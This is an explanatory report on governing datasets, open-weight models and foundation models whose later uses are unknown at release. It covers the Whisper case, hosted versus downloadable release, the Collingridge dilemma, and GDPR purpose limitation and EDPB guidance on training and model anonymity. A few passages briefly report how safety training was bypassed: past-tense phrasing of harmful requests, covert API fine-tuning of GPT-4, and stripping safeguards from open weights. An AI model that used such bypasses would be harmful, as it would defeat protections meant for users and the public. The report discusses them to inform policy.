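# Governing AI datasets, open weights and foundation models whose later uses are unknown at release

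## Why the uses of a dataset or model are hard to know at release

Most datasets and trained models used in artificial intelligence (AI) can do more than one job. A collection of photographs can train a program that sorts holiday snaps, or one that picks a face out of a crowd. A language model can draft a legal letter or a fraudulent email. A general-purpose artifact is a dataset, a file of model weights or a model that can serve many tasks its maker did not choose. Upstream governance means rules that bind the maker or releaser of such an artifact, at or before release. Downstream use is whatever anyone later does with it, including changing it. Upstream governance is difficult because the rules have to work before most of the downstream use exists.

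A dataset is an organized collection of examples, such as sentences, images or recordings. When developers train a model on a dataset, the model makes a guess about an example, a program measures the error, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal values, called weights, so that the next guess is slightly better. A trained model is essentially one setting of billions of weights, as Stanford HAI's page *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) explains, so a person who has the weights file and the software to run it has the model. Open weights are weights that anyone can download.

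Bommasani and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for models that developers train on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks. They considered "general-purpose model" but rejected it because it doesn't convey how unfinished these models are. The usual way to finish one is fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a new task through further training, typically on a much smaller dataset. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training, according to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025). A fine-tuned model is a derivative, meaning a dataset or model made from an earlier one, and it can have derivatives of its own.

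### One model's path from recording to clinic

Bommasani and colleagues divide the life of a foundation model into data creation, curation, training, adaptation and deployment. Release falls between training and adaptation, and is usually when the model changes hands. Whisper, a speech recognition model OpenAI released in 2022, went through all these stages in public view.

OpenAI's Whisper model began with recordings of people talking. People who make data mostly do so for their own purposes, which may not include training a model, and they seldom control more than the decision to record or publish. OpenAI controlled the next two steps. It assembled the training data, which Hugging Face's *Whisper* page puts at 680,000 hours of labelled audio, and it chose the model's design and training tasks. It then put the weights online free of charge, under a licence that lets anyone use, alter and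 redistribute them. Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts models for download, controls whether its own copy stays up.

After Whisper's release, others decided how to use it. Nabla, a company with offices in France and the United States, fine-tuned it on medical language and sold a tool that transcribes and summarises conversations between doctors and patients. By October 2024, more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using the tool, and Nabla estimated that it had been used for about 7 million medical visits, according to the Associated Press article *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024). OpenAI had advised against using Whisper in "high-risk domains". Nabla's tool also erased the original audio, which the company said was for data safety, so nobody could check a transcript against what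 the patient had said. As the last step, clinicians had to edit and approve each note.

Developers in Malaysia tuned Whisper for Malay. Others trained two new models, Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper, on transcripts that Whisper had produced. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) concludes that "a defect in Whisper is not contained to Whisper."

Nobody in this chain saw all of it, since OpenAI knew the training data but had no say in whether the audio was erased, and Nabla, which knew its customers, took no part in the training. Williams and colleagues describe this as a general problem, in which downstream developers often know too little about the underlying model to spot the risks their changes create, and upstream developers cannot predict every change.

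### Unknown users, unknown uses, unknown capabilities

"We cannot know how this will be used" runs together several kinds of ignorance, and they call for different rules.

People who release a dataset or model may not know who will obtain it. Burke and Schellmann report that one version of Whisper was downloaded from Hugging Face more than 4.2 million times in one month of 2024, but a download count doesn't show who the users are. Those who modify foundation models include hobbyists, academics, multinational companies and some criminals. If the concern is unknown users, the appropriate rules govern access through registration, identity checks, or controlled access, which means release only to approved users for approved projects.

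A developer can know who is using its model without knowing what they will use it for. Nabla was an identifiable firm with a lawful product, and an identity check would presumably have let it through. But OpenAI could not determine in advance that a model it had released mainly for research, as The Decoder reported at the time, would end up writing medical notes. OpenAI conceded in the model card, the document that accompanies the weights on Hugging Face, that after release it is "impossible to restrict access to only 'intended' uses". Unknown uses call for rules about purpose. A licence can forbid certain applications, a law can tie data to the reason for its collection, and a regulator can put duties on whoever brings the model into a hospital.

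A model may also have capabilities that nobody has found by the time it is released. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI built in 2020, was capable of in-context learning, which meant a user could set it a new task by describing the task in the prompt, with no further training. According to Bommasani and colleagues, OpenAI had neither trained the model for this nor expected it. The natural remedy is to test models before release and apply a capability threshold, which triggers extra duties based on what a model can do or the computing power used to train it, whatever its use.

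Testing also has limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes researchers who got past safety training merely by putting harmful requests in the past tense. Others fine-tuned language models to sound warm, which made the models 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. A model's abilities can also improve after release. Williams and colleagues cite work by Davidson and others on cheap improvements after training, such as teaching a model to use a search engine. Most of those improvements raised test performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. A developer can try to anticipate such changes by fine-tuning its own model for harmful tasks before release. OpenAI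 did this with its gpt-oss models in 2025 and reported that the fine-tuned versions stayed below its threshold for high capability.

When OpenAI released Whisper, it disclosed that the model sometimes produces text that nobody spoke. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* reports that Koenecke and colleagues later measured the problem by running more than 13,000 clips from a research collection through the model. They found invented phrases or sentences in roughly 1% of the transcripts. About 38% of the inventions were explicitly harmful, for instance because they added violence to an innocent remark. One transcript included a non-existent drug, "hyperactivated antibiotics".

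A better test in 2022 would have helped by measuring the defect. But OpenAI had already published the warning, and clinics adopted the tool anyway. The resulting harm is hard to estimate because the consultations are confidential and the audio is gone. The missing safeguard was a rule about how the tool could be used. For GPT-3, by contrast, a duty to declare purposes would have helped little, because nobody can declare a use for an undiscovered ability.

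### Copies that nobody can recall

Some developers keep a model entirely to themselves. Others let people use it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model on the developer's servers. Some of these developers also allow fine-tuning through the API. Still others publish the weights, with or without the training data and code.

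The important distinction is between hosting a model and releasing it for download. A company that hosts a model can watch for abuse, limit how fast anyone uses it, cut off a customer, update the safeguards or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes these controls and points out that the company loses all of them over any downloaded copy. Whoever holds the copy can retrain it, remove its safety mechanisms, connect it to other software and pass it on, and the developer may never find out. Hugging Face or GitHub can delete a file, which does hinder casual wrongdoers, but determined ones will look for a copy that somebody else has saved. A host can also fix a model for all its users at once, whereas a corrected set of weights helps only those who install it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls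 such releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. Much the same is true of a dataset once people have copied it.

Hosting a model gives less control than this contrast suggests. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that even a host has only a narrow view of what its customers do with the answers. Researchers have covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's API until it acted on harmful instructions. Outsiders can also train a smaller model on a hosted model's outputs, a technique called distillation, and so copy part of its ability without access to the weights. A host is not much better than an open releaser at foreseeing uses, but it has the advantage of being able to discover them and respond.

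The ability to withdraw a model after release also has drawbacks, often for people a regulator does not have in mind. Open weights let a hospital run a model on its own machines and keep patient data there, and they let speakers of a language that large companies neglect adapt a model for themselves. If OpenAI could withdraw Whisper from a fraudster's laptop, it could also withdraw it from the developers who tuned it for Malay. Whether a particular release adds danger beyond what existing tools and closed models already allow (its marginal risk) is a separate question. The fact that a release cannot be undone does not settle that question, but it makes a wrong answer more serious.

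### The Collingridge dilemma

The problem is older than AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that when a technology is new and easy to steer, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify steering it. By the time the consequences are plain, control "has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the motor car. In 1908 a government could have changed the car's design or use with little trouble, but nobody could have foreseen smog or the effects of leaded petrol. Decades later the damage was obvious, but too much else depended on the car to change it easily.

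Collingridge thought trying to improve forecasting was futile. He recommended decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and where finding and undoing it costs little. He also suggested keeping several technical options open and managing how far a society comes to depend on any one of them. Genus and Stirling (2018) argue in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that later writers have tended to neglect this side of his work and to cite the dilemma without engaging much with the rest.

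By his standard, publishing weights is close to the worst case. Society lost control over the car over decades, as roads, suburbs and industries grew up around it, but a developer loses control over a downloadable model within hours of release, when it knows least about the model's uses. A staged release, in which a developer offers a model to progressively larger groups, is easier to correct, at least until the last stage.

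Keeping a decision correctable takes money and time, and Croy objects that if early ignorance were as deep as Collingridge held, nobody could tell how much of either to spend. Croy answers that ignorance comes in degrees. The consequences of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the petrol car in 1908, because people had the petrol car to learn from. The same seems true of many AI releases. OpenAI did not foresee Nabla's use of Whisper, but it did know that Whisper's transcripts could contain made-up text and which settings to worry about. An upstream rule therefore doesn't require perfect foresight, but it does need a way to act on partial knowledge, and two established bodies of rules offer one.

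Purpose limitation, a principle of data protection law, requires anyone who collects personal data to specify the purposes at the outset and forbids later reuse incompatible with them. Collectors must therefore decide how the data will be used when control is easy. A holder who later thinks of a new use must generally check that it fits the original purpose, which in Europe means applying a compatible-use test.

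In dual-use research oversight, reviewers start by asking what serious harm anyone could do with the results of legitimate research, most prominently experiments on pathogens. Before the results are published, reviewers can call for changes to the work or to how the scientists publish it.

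## The European test for reusing personal data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Article 5(1)(b) sets out the principle of purpose limitation, which requires "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars later use that is incompatible with them. Both duties predate the GDPR. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) describes the GDPR as a refinement of a 1995 directive that few companies obeyed because the fines were small. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also requires "specified purposes", so the principle has constitutional rank.

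### How specific a purpose must be

A controller has to settle its purpose before it collects any data, and that purpose must be specified, explicit and legitimate. Biega and Finck (2021) explain these terms in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*. A specified purpose is precise enough to show which safeguards the data need. An explicit purpose is clear to the people concerned, and a legitimate one complies with the law in general, including employment and discrimination law.

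The most detailed official guidance is Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation (WP203), issued by the Article 29 Working Party, a body of national data protection authorities that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) later replaced. Under the opinion, a purpose such as "improving user experience" is generally too vague. How much detail a controller must give depends on the setting, so a small shop can say less than a multinational, and a company that offers email, photo storage and social networking has to be clear about each. One overall purpose can cover several related operations, but a controller may not choose a broad purpose to cover uses only remotely connected with it. The Dutch authority enforced this standard in 2014 with a cease-and-desist order against Google, on the ground that "the provision of the Google service" was not specific enough.

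Funta and Kohlenz (2026), in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, argue that "machine learning" also isn't specific enough by itself as a purpose, because a company that explores data for patterns cannot tell customers in advance what it will find or do with the result. The company could instead state what the model is for. Biega and Finck think that a video service would very likely satisfy the authorities if it wrote "provide personalized video recommendations", even though it might do exactly the same things with the data as a service that wrote "improving user experience". They regard the requirement to specify a purpose as largely an exercise in "skilled legal drafting", and think the ban on incompatible reuse constrains companies much more.

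### The five factors, applied to a shop

A new purpose can differ from the original one and still be compatible with it. Article 6(4) lists five factors for the controller to consider when deciding whether the two are compatible. The controller can skip this test if the people concerned consent to the new purpose, or if an EU or national law provides for the reuse and is a necessary and proportionate means of protecting an important public objective. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, Judgment of 2 March 2023, C-268/21, Norra Stockholm Bygg* describes a dispute about such a law. The dispute arose in Swedish civil proceedings over the production of an electronic staff register kept for tax control.

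Suppose an online shop collected purchase records to take payment and deliver orders. It now wants to use them to train a model that recommends products, and later to train another that estimates whether a customer would repay a loan. No law provides for either reuse, and Funta and Kohlenz doubt that marketing could ever qualify as an important public objective. They are also sceptical about consent, since customers can't meaningfully agree to uses that the company itself can't yet describe. The shop therefore has to rely on the test for both reuses.

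Factor (a) is any link between the original purpose and the new one. WP203 tells controllers to look at the substance of the relationship, not just the wording. Recommending products and delivering them are both part of running a shop, so there is some link, although delivery doesn't depend on recommendations. Credit scoring is part of lending, which is a different business. The shop has to compare credit scoring with delivery, the original purpose, not with the recommendations it introduced in between. Funta and Kohlenz insist on this because a controller could otherwise move from deliveries to recommendations, then to spending profiles, then to credit scores, and pass the test at each step.

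Factor (b) is the context of collection, in particular the relationship between the controller and the people concerned. It depends on what those people could reasonably expect. Most online shoppers have seen product suggestions before and would expect them, but few would expect a grocery order to count against them when they apply for a loan. Biega and Finck point out a weakness in this factor. People understand little of what companies do with data, and their expectations follow practice, so an intrusive use can become acceptable simply because enough companies have adopted it.

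Factor (c) is the nature of the data. The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" such as health, religion, ethnic origin and sexual orientation, and to criminal records. The shop's database has no health column, but it may list pregnancy tests. Biega (2023) argues in *Data Repurposing through Compatibility* that a careful controller should also ask what a model could predict from the data, and cites earlier work that inferred sexual orientation from film ratings. This factor counts against both of the shop's models unless the shop first removes the revealing products.

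Factor (d) is the possible consequences for the people concerned. A poor recommendation usually does a customer no harm, although one that reveals a pregnancy to the rest of the household could do real harm. A poor credit score can prevent someone from getting a loan. Funta and Kohlenz would make the assessment stricter the more a system predicts or influences what individuals do. This clearly applies to credit scoring, and to some extent to a recommender, which is designed to change what people buy.

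Factor (e) is the existence of safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes and storing the key separately. The shop could pseudonymise its records before training, drop medical products and let customers opt out. These steps would considerably help the recommender pass the test, but they would help the credit model less because a lender has to attach the score to a named applicant.

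On these facts, the recommender would probably pass if it had good safeguards, and the credit model would probably fail. Neither outcome is certain, because Article 6(4) doesn't weight the factors or set a threshold for passing. Lawyers also disagree about how to combine them. Funta and Kohlenz want controllers to assess all five together, whereas Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* treats them as examples and suggests that meeting even one may be enough. On that reading, encryption alone might allow the credit model to pass. The wording of Article 6(4) favours Funta and Kohlenz, because it requires controllers to consider all the listed factors and allows them to add others.

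Even a compatible reuse needs a legal basis under Article 6(1), such as consent, a contract or the controller's legitimate interests. Recital 50 in the GDPR's preamble complicates this by saying that a compatible reuse needs no legal basis separate from the original one. Funta and Kohlenz, in line with the authorities, still treat compatibility and lawfulness as separate requirements. The shop therefore can't assume that its legal basis for using an address to deliver a parcel also covers training a model on that address.

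### The Digi case

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered the test in *Case C-77/21* (2022), which concerned Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider. After a technical fault in April 2018, Digi copied about a third of its customer data into a separate database for testing, according to Data Protection Insider's *CJEU Rules on Purpose Limitation and Storage Limitation*. It fixed the errors but did not delete the copy. In September 2019 an ethical hacker got into the test database, which held the details of some 322,000 customers, and told the company. Digi reported the breach, and the Hungarian authority fined it about €270,000 for breaching both purpose limitation and storage limitation, which lets a controller keep personal data only as long as its purposes require.

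Digi challenged the fine in a Budapest court, which referred questions to the CJEU. GALA's *To copy or not to copy* sets out the company's arguments. Digi said that purpose limitation does not prohibit copying, and that a parallel database was at most a security problem. It also said that keeping a second copy could not breach storage limitation, because it was entitled to hold the same customer data in its main database.

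The CJEU partly agreed with Digi about the copying. According to Mondaq's *CJEU clarifies the interpretation of purpose and storage limitation principles*, the court held that purpose limitation does not necessarily stop a controller from putting customer data into a test database, provided this is compatible with the original purposes. Digi had collected the data to conclude and carry out subscription contracts. Correcting errors helped it do that, which Bird & Bird treat as the reason the copying was compatible. The CJEU left the final assessment to the Budapest court, but it ruled that a controller may not keep such a copy for longer than the tests and repairs require. Digi had kept its copy for many months after it was needed, and its right to hold the original data did not cover this.

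This was an easy case for compatibility, since the company, the customers and the service all stayed the same. It gives little guidance on how far a controller can go in moving data into a different line of business, as the shop would with credit scoring. The ruling on storage is more demanding, because it requires a controller to know what each copy is for and when that purpose has been fulfilled. This is feasible for a company with two databases but hardly feasible for someone who has put a dataset online.

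### The exception for research

Article 5(1)(b) makes an exception for scientific and historical research, statistics and archiving in the public interest. It treats further use for these purposes as compatible, so the controller does not have to go through the five factors. Article 89(1) still requires safeguards, above all that researchers use no more personal data than they need. They must use anonymised data if the work can be done with it, and otherwise they should pseudonymise the data unless the research requires names.

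This makes the definition of research important. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), which it published in draft in April, proposes six indicators:

- a methodical and systematic approach
- adherence to the ethical standards of the field
- results that others can verify, and that the researchers share
- researchers who are qualified and independent
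- the aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing
- the potential to produce new knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways

A project with all six counts as research in the legal sense. If some are missing, the controller has to show why the project should qualify anyway. A project with a commercial motive can still qualify. In one of the guidelines' examples, a start-up studies bias in generative AI with a university, submits to ethical review and publishes a peer-reviewed paper. This counts as research even though the start-up may exploit the results. A retailer that analyses its customers' purchases to plan its marketing does not qualify, because its own marketing staff do the work, nobody else sees the results, and the only aim is to sell more. The shop with the credit model would have the same problem.

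The exception is broad for projects that qualify. The guidelines give the example of an institute that collects social media posts to study a dialect and then, without applying the test, reuses them to build a spelling app for a further study. A controller can also give personal data to another organisation for that organisation's research, and neither has to apply the test. The test applies again if someone wants to use research data for another purpose, such as a commercial product. The EDPB also does not let controllers store data for "generic scientific research purposes". They must name at least an area of research and explain roughly what they intend to do in it.

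Some of the safeguards in the guidelines amount to controlled access. In one example, a public agency holds pseudonymised records about school pupils. Qualified researchers apply with a plan, sign confidentiality agreements and work on the data remotely, downloading only aggregate figures. The guidelines also suggest contracts that limit what a recipient may do with the data. Someone who posts a dataset for research on an open download page can't vet applicants this way or tell which downloaders are researchers.

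CIPL (2026), a data policy think tank, criticises the draft as too narrow, arguing that scientific research already has a well-established and broad meaning in EU law. Recital 159 of the GDPR supports this, as it includes technological development and privately funded research. Biega and Finck worry instead that companies could pass off product development as research. At Google, for instance, research scientists sit in engineering teams and many develop products, so a job title doesn't show whether someone's work is research. The dispute may move from guidance into legislation, as a working document from the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) negotiations proposes a definition that draws on the EDPB's indicators.

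The exception for statistics could matter even more to people who train models. Recital 162 limits it to aggregate results that nobody uses to support decisions about particular individuals. Biega and Finck suggest that training a model on many people's data might therefore count as statistics, while applying it to one customer would not. On this reading, a company could use the exception to predict how many customers will leave next year, but not to choose which ones to offer a discount. The line is harder to draw for some recommendation systems, in which the same calculation both trains the model and produces each person's results. It is also hard to draw for general-purpose models, because the developer trains the model and somebody else may use it to make decisions about individuals.

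### Attempts to measure compatibility

Biega (2023) investigated how much of the compatible-use test a computer could do. Biega used MovieLens-100k, a collection of 100,000 film ratings by 943 people, and imagined a streaming service that adds a new genre. The question was whether the service could use its existing ratings to recommend the new films, on the ground that the purposes are compatible.

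Biega measured the link between genres in two ways. The first was overlap, the share of films in one genre that are also labelled as another. This was 0.79 for animation and children's films, which suggests a close link, yet adults who enjoy animation might be surprised to receive suggestions for children's films. For extending a children's service to comedies or adventure films, the overlap was a fairly high 0.34, although some of those films are unsuitable for children. The second method compared people's average ratings across genres. The correlation was 0.73 for drama and romance, and 0.61 for children's films and animation. Ratings have their own biases, however, since some people score everything highly.

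Neither method establishes what score makes two purposes legally compatible. Biega concluded that such scores can inform the person who decides but can't replace that person. The experiment also tested only a mild change of purpose, since the service still recommended films. The measures no longer work if a company switches from recommending films to predicting customers' ages. Biega suggests that the company should perhaps presume the purposes incompatible in that case, unless it can develop a better measure.

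In the same study, Biega argues for applying the test more often. A company can change what it does to people without changing its stated purpose, for example by adopting a stronger algorithm or merging two sets of records. Biega cites research on Wikipedia which found that predictions about inactive users can become more accurate as other people contribute data. Someone who left years ago might therefore become easier to profile, even if the company announces no new purpose. Biega proposes monitoring systems continuously and calling in a data protection specialist when measures such as the accuracy of sensitive predictions change significantly.

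### Whether the test works

The compatible-use test helps considerably with unknown uses because a controller doesn't have to foresee every use when it collects data. It must examine each new use when it arises, when it knows what the use is and has a better idea of who might be harmed. This is close to what Collingridge wanted, a decision that people can revisit as they learn more.

The controller that wants to reuse the data also applies the test, and it normally needs nobody's approval. Biega searched a public database of GDPR enforcement and, as of August 2023, found only one penalty that cited Article 6(4), against a controller that had not carried out the assessment at all. The count understates enforcement somewhat, because authorities also punish misuse directly under Article 5(1)(b). Biega and Finck mention a Spanish bank, fined in 2020 for processing a customer's data for sixteen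 years after the business relationship had ended, and a Belgian school that exposed parents' email addresses to one another. Still, there is little sign that authorities check whether companies that perform the test do so honestly.

Broad purposes are probably the larger loophole. In 2023 the purposes Google listed for account data included "Provide our services" and "Develop new services", and Biega observes that a generous reading of the first could cover every computation the company performs. If a purpose covers everything, no use counts as new and the test never applies. This rewards vagueness, because a company that defines its purposes narrowly will face the test more often. WP203 forbids such vague purposes, but that helps only where an authority enforces it.

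Moerel and Prins argued in 2016 that the purpose limitation principle would have to be abandoned because so much of the value of data now comes from reuse. Biega and Finck disagree. They cite studies of personalised search and other services in which extra data brought diminishing returns, and infer that companies could often manage with less. They would also make purposes more concrete by requiring a company to state which function it wants to improve and how it will measure the improvement. An outdoor shop that collected ratings to improve its recommendations of hiking gear could then argue that recommending hiking clothes is compatible, because the same data improve both.

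This would make vague purposes harder to defend, but a statistical link is a poor guide to whether a reuse is acceptable. Purchase records may well help predict who repays a loan, which is why a lender would want them. The method seems safest for small changes within one service, with a presumption against larger ones. Biega and Finck also concede that outsiders have almost no way to check whether a company's stated purposes match what it does with the data.

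The test also applies only when somebody reuses personal data. If the shop trained the credit model itself and gave a lender only the weights, the lender would receive no purchase records and might argue that it had nothing to assess. That argument depends on whether personal data can be extracted from the model, a question the EDPB took up in a 2024 opinion. This possible gap is one reason some scholars want to bind the model itself to a purpose.

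## AI training under European data protection law

The lender's argument works only if the shop's credit model contains no personal data. In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB how to tell whether a model does. It also asked how developers can justify training on personal data and what should happen to a model that was trained unlawfully. National authorities had no common position at the time. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) followed in December. It gives the authorities considerations to apply case by case, and few firm rules.

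The EDPB left the compatible-use test in Article 6(4) out of the opinion. In paragraph 17 it acknowledged that the test may matter when companies develop and deploy models, but left national authorities to assess when. This is a considerable gap. If a company wants to train a model on old customer messages that it collected to run a messaging service, the question is whether training is compatible with that original purpose. The opinion covers how to describe the purpose of training and find a legal basis for it, but a company could do both properly and still fail the test.

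### Stating a purpose when nobody has chosen a use

Under paragraph 64 of the EDPB's opinion, the controller must first identify which processing activity it is describing and then state its purpose. Collecting data, training a model and running it for customers may be one activity or several, with different organisations responsible for each. A bank that builds a fraud detector knows its purpose from the start, but the developer of a general-purpose model may not have decided who will deploy it or why. The EDPB doesn't accept that as a reason to say nothing. Some of the deployment context should already be clear, and the developer has to consider how it affects the purpose of development.

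The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) says authorities should expect developers to give "a certain degree of detail" about the purpose of processing personal data. The EDPB's examples are the type of model, its expected functions and any other relevant context the developer already knows. The context could include whether the developer will keep the model in-house or distribute it, and whether the model is mainly for research or commerce. The developer also has to explain how these details relate to the purpose.

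"Developing an AI model" would be too vague as a purpose by this standard. But OpenAI could probably have met the standard for Whisper with one sentence describing a speech recognition model that transcribes many languages, for open release, mainly to researchers. Nabla's medical notes would have fit that description because they involve transcribing consultations. A purpose written this way specifies what a model does but very little about where people will use it.

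France's data protection authority, the CNIL, addressed general-purpose systems earlier in 2024 in its guidance on defining a purpose for AI development. Developers must name the type of system, such as a large language model or an image generator, and list the functions and capabilities they can reasonably foresee. "Developing a generative AI model" is not specific enough because it lists no capabilities. An acceptable purpose would be developing a language model that answers questions, writes text, translates and summarises. As good practice, the CNIL also recommends naming the riskiest foreseeable capabilities, the functions the developer has excluded by design, and the conditions of use, such as open release or API access.

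The EDPB and the CNIL want similar information, but the CNIL requires items that the EDPB offers only as examples. The CNIL's optional items seem more useful than its compulsory ones, because an authority can hold a developer to a list of excluded functions, while a list of what a language model can do rules out almost nothing. Neither regulator's approach can cover a capability that nobody has discovered yet, as was once the case with GPT-3's in-context learning.

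The EDPB returned to the subject in July 2026, in draft guidance on web scraping, the use of software to copy large amounts of material from websites. On purpose limitation, its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) mostly refer back to paragraph 64. They also advise developers on how to describe their interest in building a general-purpose model before they have settled on a use. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* notes that the 2024 opinion had not addressed this point. The EDPB recommends stating the objective of the development, in particular whether it is commercial, public or scientific, and whether it is internal or external to the organisation. "Commercial and external" would describe most companies that sell models. The consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board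 opened consultation on draft guidelines on web scraping* (2026).

### Legitimate interest in three steps

Training on personal data needs a legal basis as well as a purpose. Consent is seldom practical for developers that scrape the web, because they have no contact with the people whose data they collect. Private developers usually rely on legitimate interest, under Article 6(1)(f). A controller can use this basis only if it meets three conditions, which the EDPB sets out in the opinion.

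The controller must first identify an interest that is lawful, clearly expressed, and real, not speculative. An interest is broader than a purpose, and means the benefit that the controller or someone else hopes to gain from the processing. The EDPB accepts that developing a conversational agent to assist users or a system to detect fraud may qualify. Most developers should meet this requirement easily.

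The processing must also be necessary, which means that it serves the purpose and that there is no less intrusive way of achieving it. If a model trained without personal data would achieve the purpose, using personal data is unnecessary. Necessity also depends on the amount of data. A well-defined purpose can constrain a developer here, since an authority can ask why a fraud detector needs holiday photographs. The developer of a model meant to discuss any subject has a reason to collect almost any text. The EDPB says in the scraping guidelines that narrowing the collection criteria may be crucial to meeting the necessity condition, but that the duty to minimise data does not prohibit training on large volumes.

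Finally, the interests and rights of the people whose data is used must not override the controller's interest. This balancing test depends on the sensitivity of the data, the scale of collection, the likely consequences and what people could reasonably expect. Mentioning training in a privacy policy does not by itself mean that people expect it. In a 2023 case about Meta, the CJEU accepted that improving a product might be a legitimate interest but doubted that it could outweigh users' rights, given the scale of Meta's processing and that users could not reasonably expect it.

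A developer can strengthen its legal case for training on personal data by adding safeguards that go beyond its legal duties. The EDPB suggests replacing names and email addresses with false ones, leaving time between collecting the data and training on them so that people can object, and offering an unconditional opt-out. The standard right to object, under Article 21, is narrower because a person has to give grounds relating to their own situation, and the controller can refuse if it shows compelling reasons to continue.

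The waiting period is important because objections are much less useful after training. In the scraping guidelines, the EDPB concedes that a developer cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. It also describes how hard it can be for people to learn that a developer has their data. In one example, a developer scrapes twenty years of social media pages and forums that may concern millions of people, and can publish a general notice because contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort. In another, a developer takes recent posts from a closed group of 5,000 identifiable people and has to inform each of them. Both results are sensible, but people in the largest collections are the least likely to hear about them in time to object. The National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) credits the EDPB with unusual candour about such limits, including that a developer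 may not know what it has collected.

According to the EDPB, authorities reviewing the balancing test may also consider whether the developer of a model with many possible uses has taken steps to limit harmful ones, such as deepfakes, disinformation and phishing. This brings data protection law closer to reviewing potential misuse than the text of Article 6 suggests. The test should be harder to pass for a company that publishes weights, since others can remove the model's safeguards through further training.

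### When a model is anonymous

A model that contains no personal data is anonymous and falls outside the GDPR, so its holder can use, sell or adapt the weights without a legal basis, a stated purpose or a compatible-use test. The EDPB rejected the idea that every trained model is anonymous. For example, a model fine-tuned on a person's voice recordings to imitate that person clearly is not.

Other models aim to learn general patterns but may still retain details about individuals. If a web page containing someone's telephone number was in the training data, the right prompt might make the model reproduce it. Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model is insignificant, and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, on purpose or by accident, is also insignificant. This must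 be true for every person in the training data, taking into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

A developer can support its claim that a model is anonymous by showing that it chose sources carefully, filtered out personal data, and used techniques such as differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no one person's data has much effect on the model. It can also test the model with attacks such as membership inference, which tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The EDPB warns that passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks the developer tried. If the developer's documentation doesn't convince a data protection authority, the authority can find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

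The standard depends partly on who can access the model. An internal model may be accessible only to employees, while an unknown number of people can examine a public one using unknown methods. A filter on a chatbot's answers lowers the risk from queries but doesn't protect against someone who has the weights. The standard is therefore strictest for models with open weights.

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) take this further and cover data generally. Under them, the same information can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on what each could do with it. Three criteria help to decide: whether someone can isolate a person's record, link it to other data, or infer things about the person from it. In a case the guidelines cite, the CJEU judged a press release by what investigative journalists could work out from it, because journalists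 were its intended readers. Applied to models, this reasoning would mean judging published weights by what specialists in data extraction could recover. A developer that supplies one customer under contract would find it easier to argue that its model is anonymous.

The anonymity test measures the risk to people in the training data, which has little to do with how harmful the model's use will be. A large language model trained on much of the web may well fail, because it is hard to show that it won't reveal anyone's details. The shop's credit model, which is much smaller and turns a list of purchases into a score, might well pass. The shop would still have needed a legal basis and a compatible purpose to train it on customers' records, and the lender would have to comply with the GDPR when it scored an applicant. But if the model passed, the lender could hold or sell the weights without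 asking whether the shop's customers had expected their purchases to be used to build a credit score.

### Models trained on unlawfully processed data

If the shop had no legal basis for training the credit model, the consequences depend on who uses the model and whether it is anonymous. The EDPB considers three scenarios.

In the simplest case, the model retains personal data and the shop uses it to score its own customers. If an authority orders the shop to delete the unlawfully processed data, the shop can no longer use those data in the model. Even without such an order, the earlier breach can count against the shop. If it relies on legitimate interest for the scoring, the balancing test must include the fact that the training was unlawful. Whether training and scoring have separate purposes depends on the facts.

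The shop might instead give the lender the model with personal data still in it. The lender then becomes responsible for its own processing and should check that the model was not trained unlawfully. It should look at where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The higher the risk to the people in the training data, the more thorough the check should be. For someone who downloads weights from a public website, this may amount to reading the documentation and searching for rulings, which won't exist if no authority has investigated the developer.

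In the last scenario, the shop trains the model unlawfully but makes it anonymous before anyone deploys it. The EDPB considers that the GDPR then does not apply to the model's operation, and that the earlier breach should not affect that operation. The lender must still handle applicants' data lawfully, but the shop's breach does not make the lender's handling unlawful. An authority can still act against the shop over the training.

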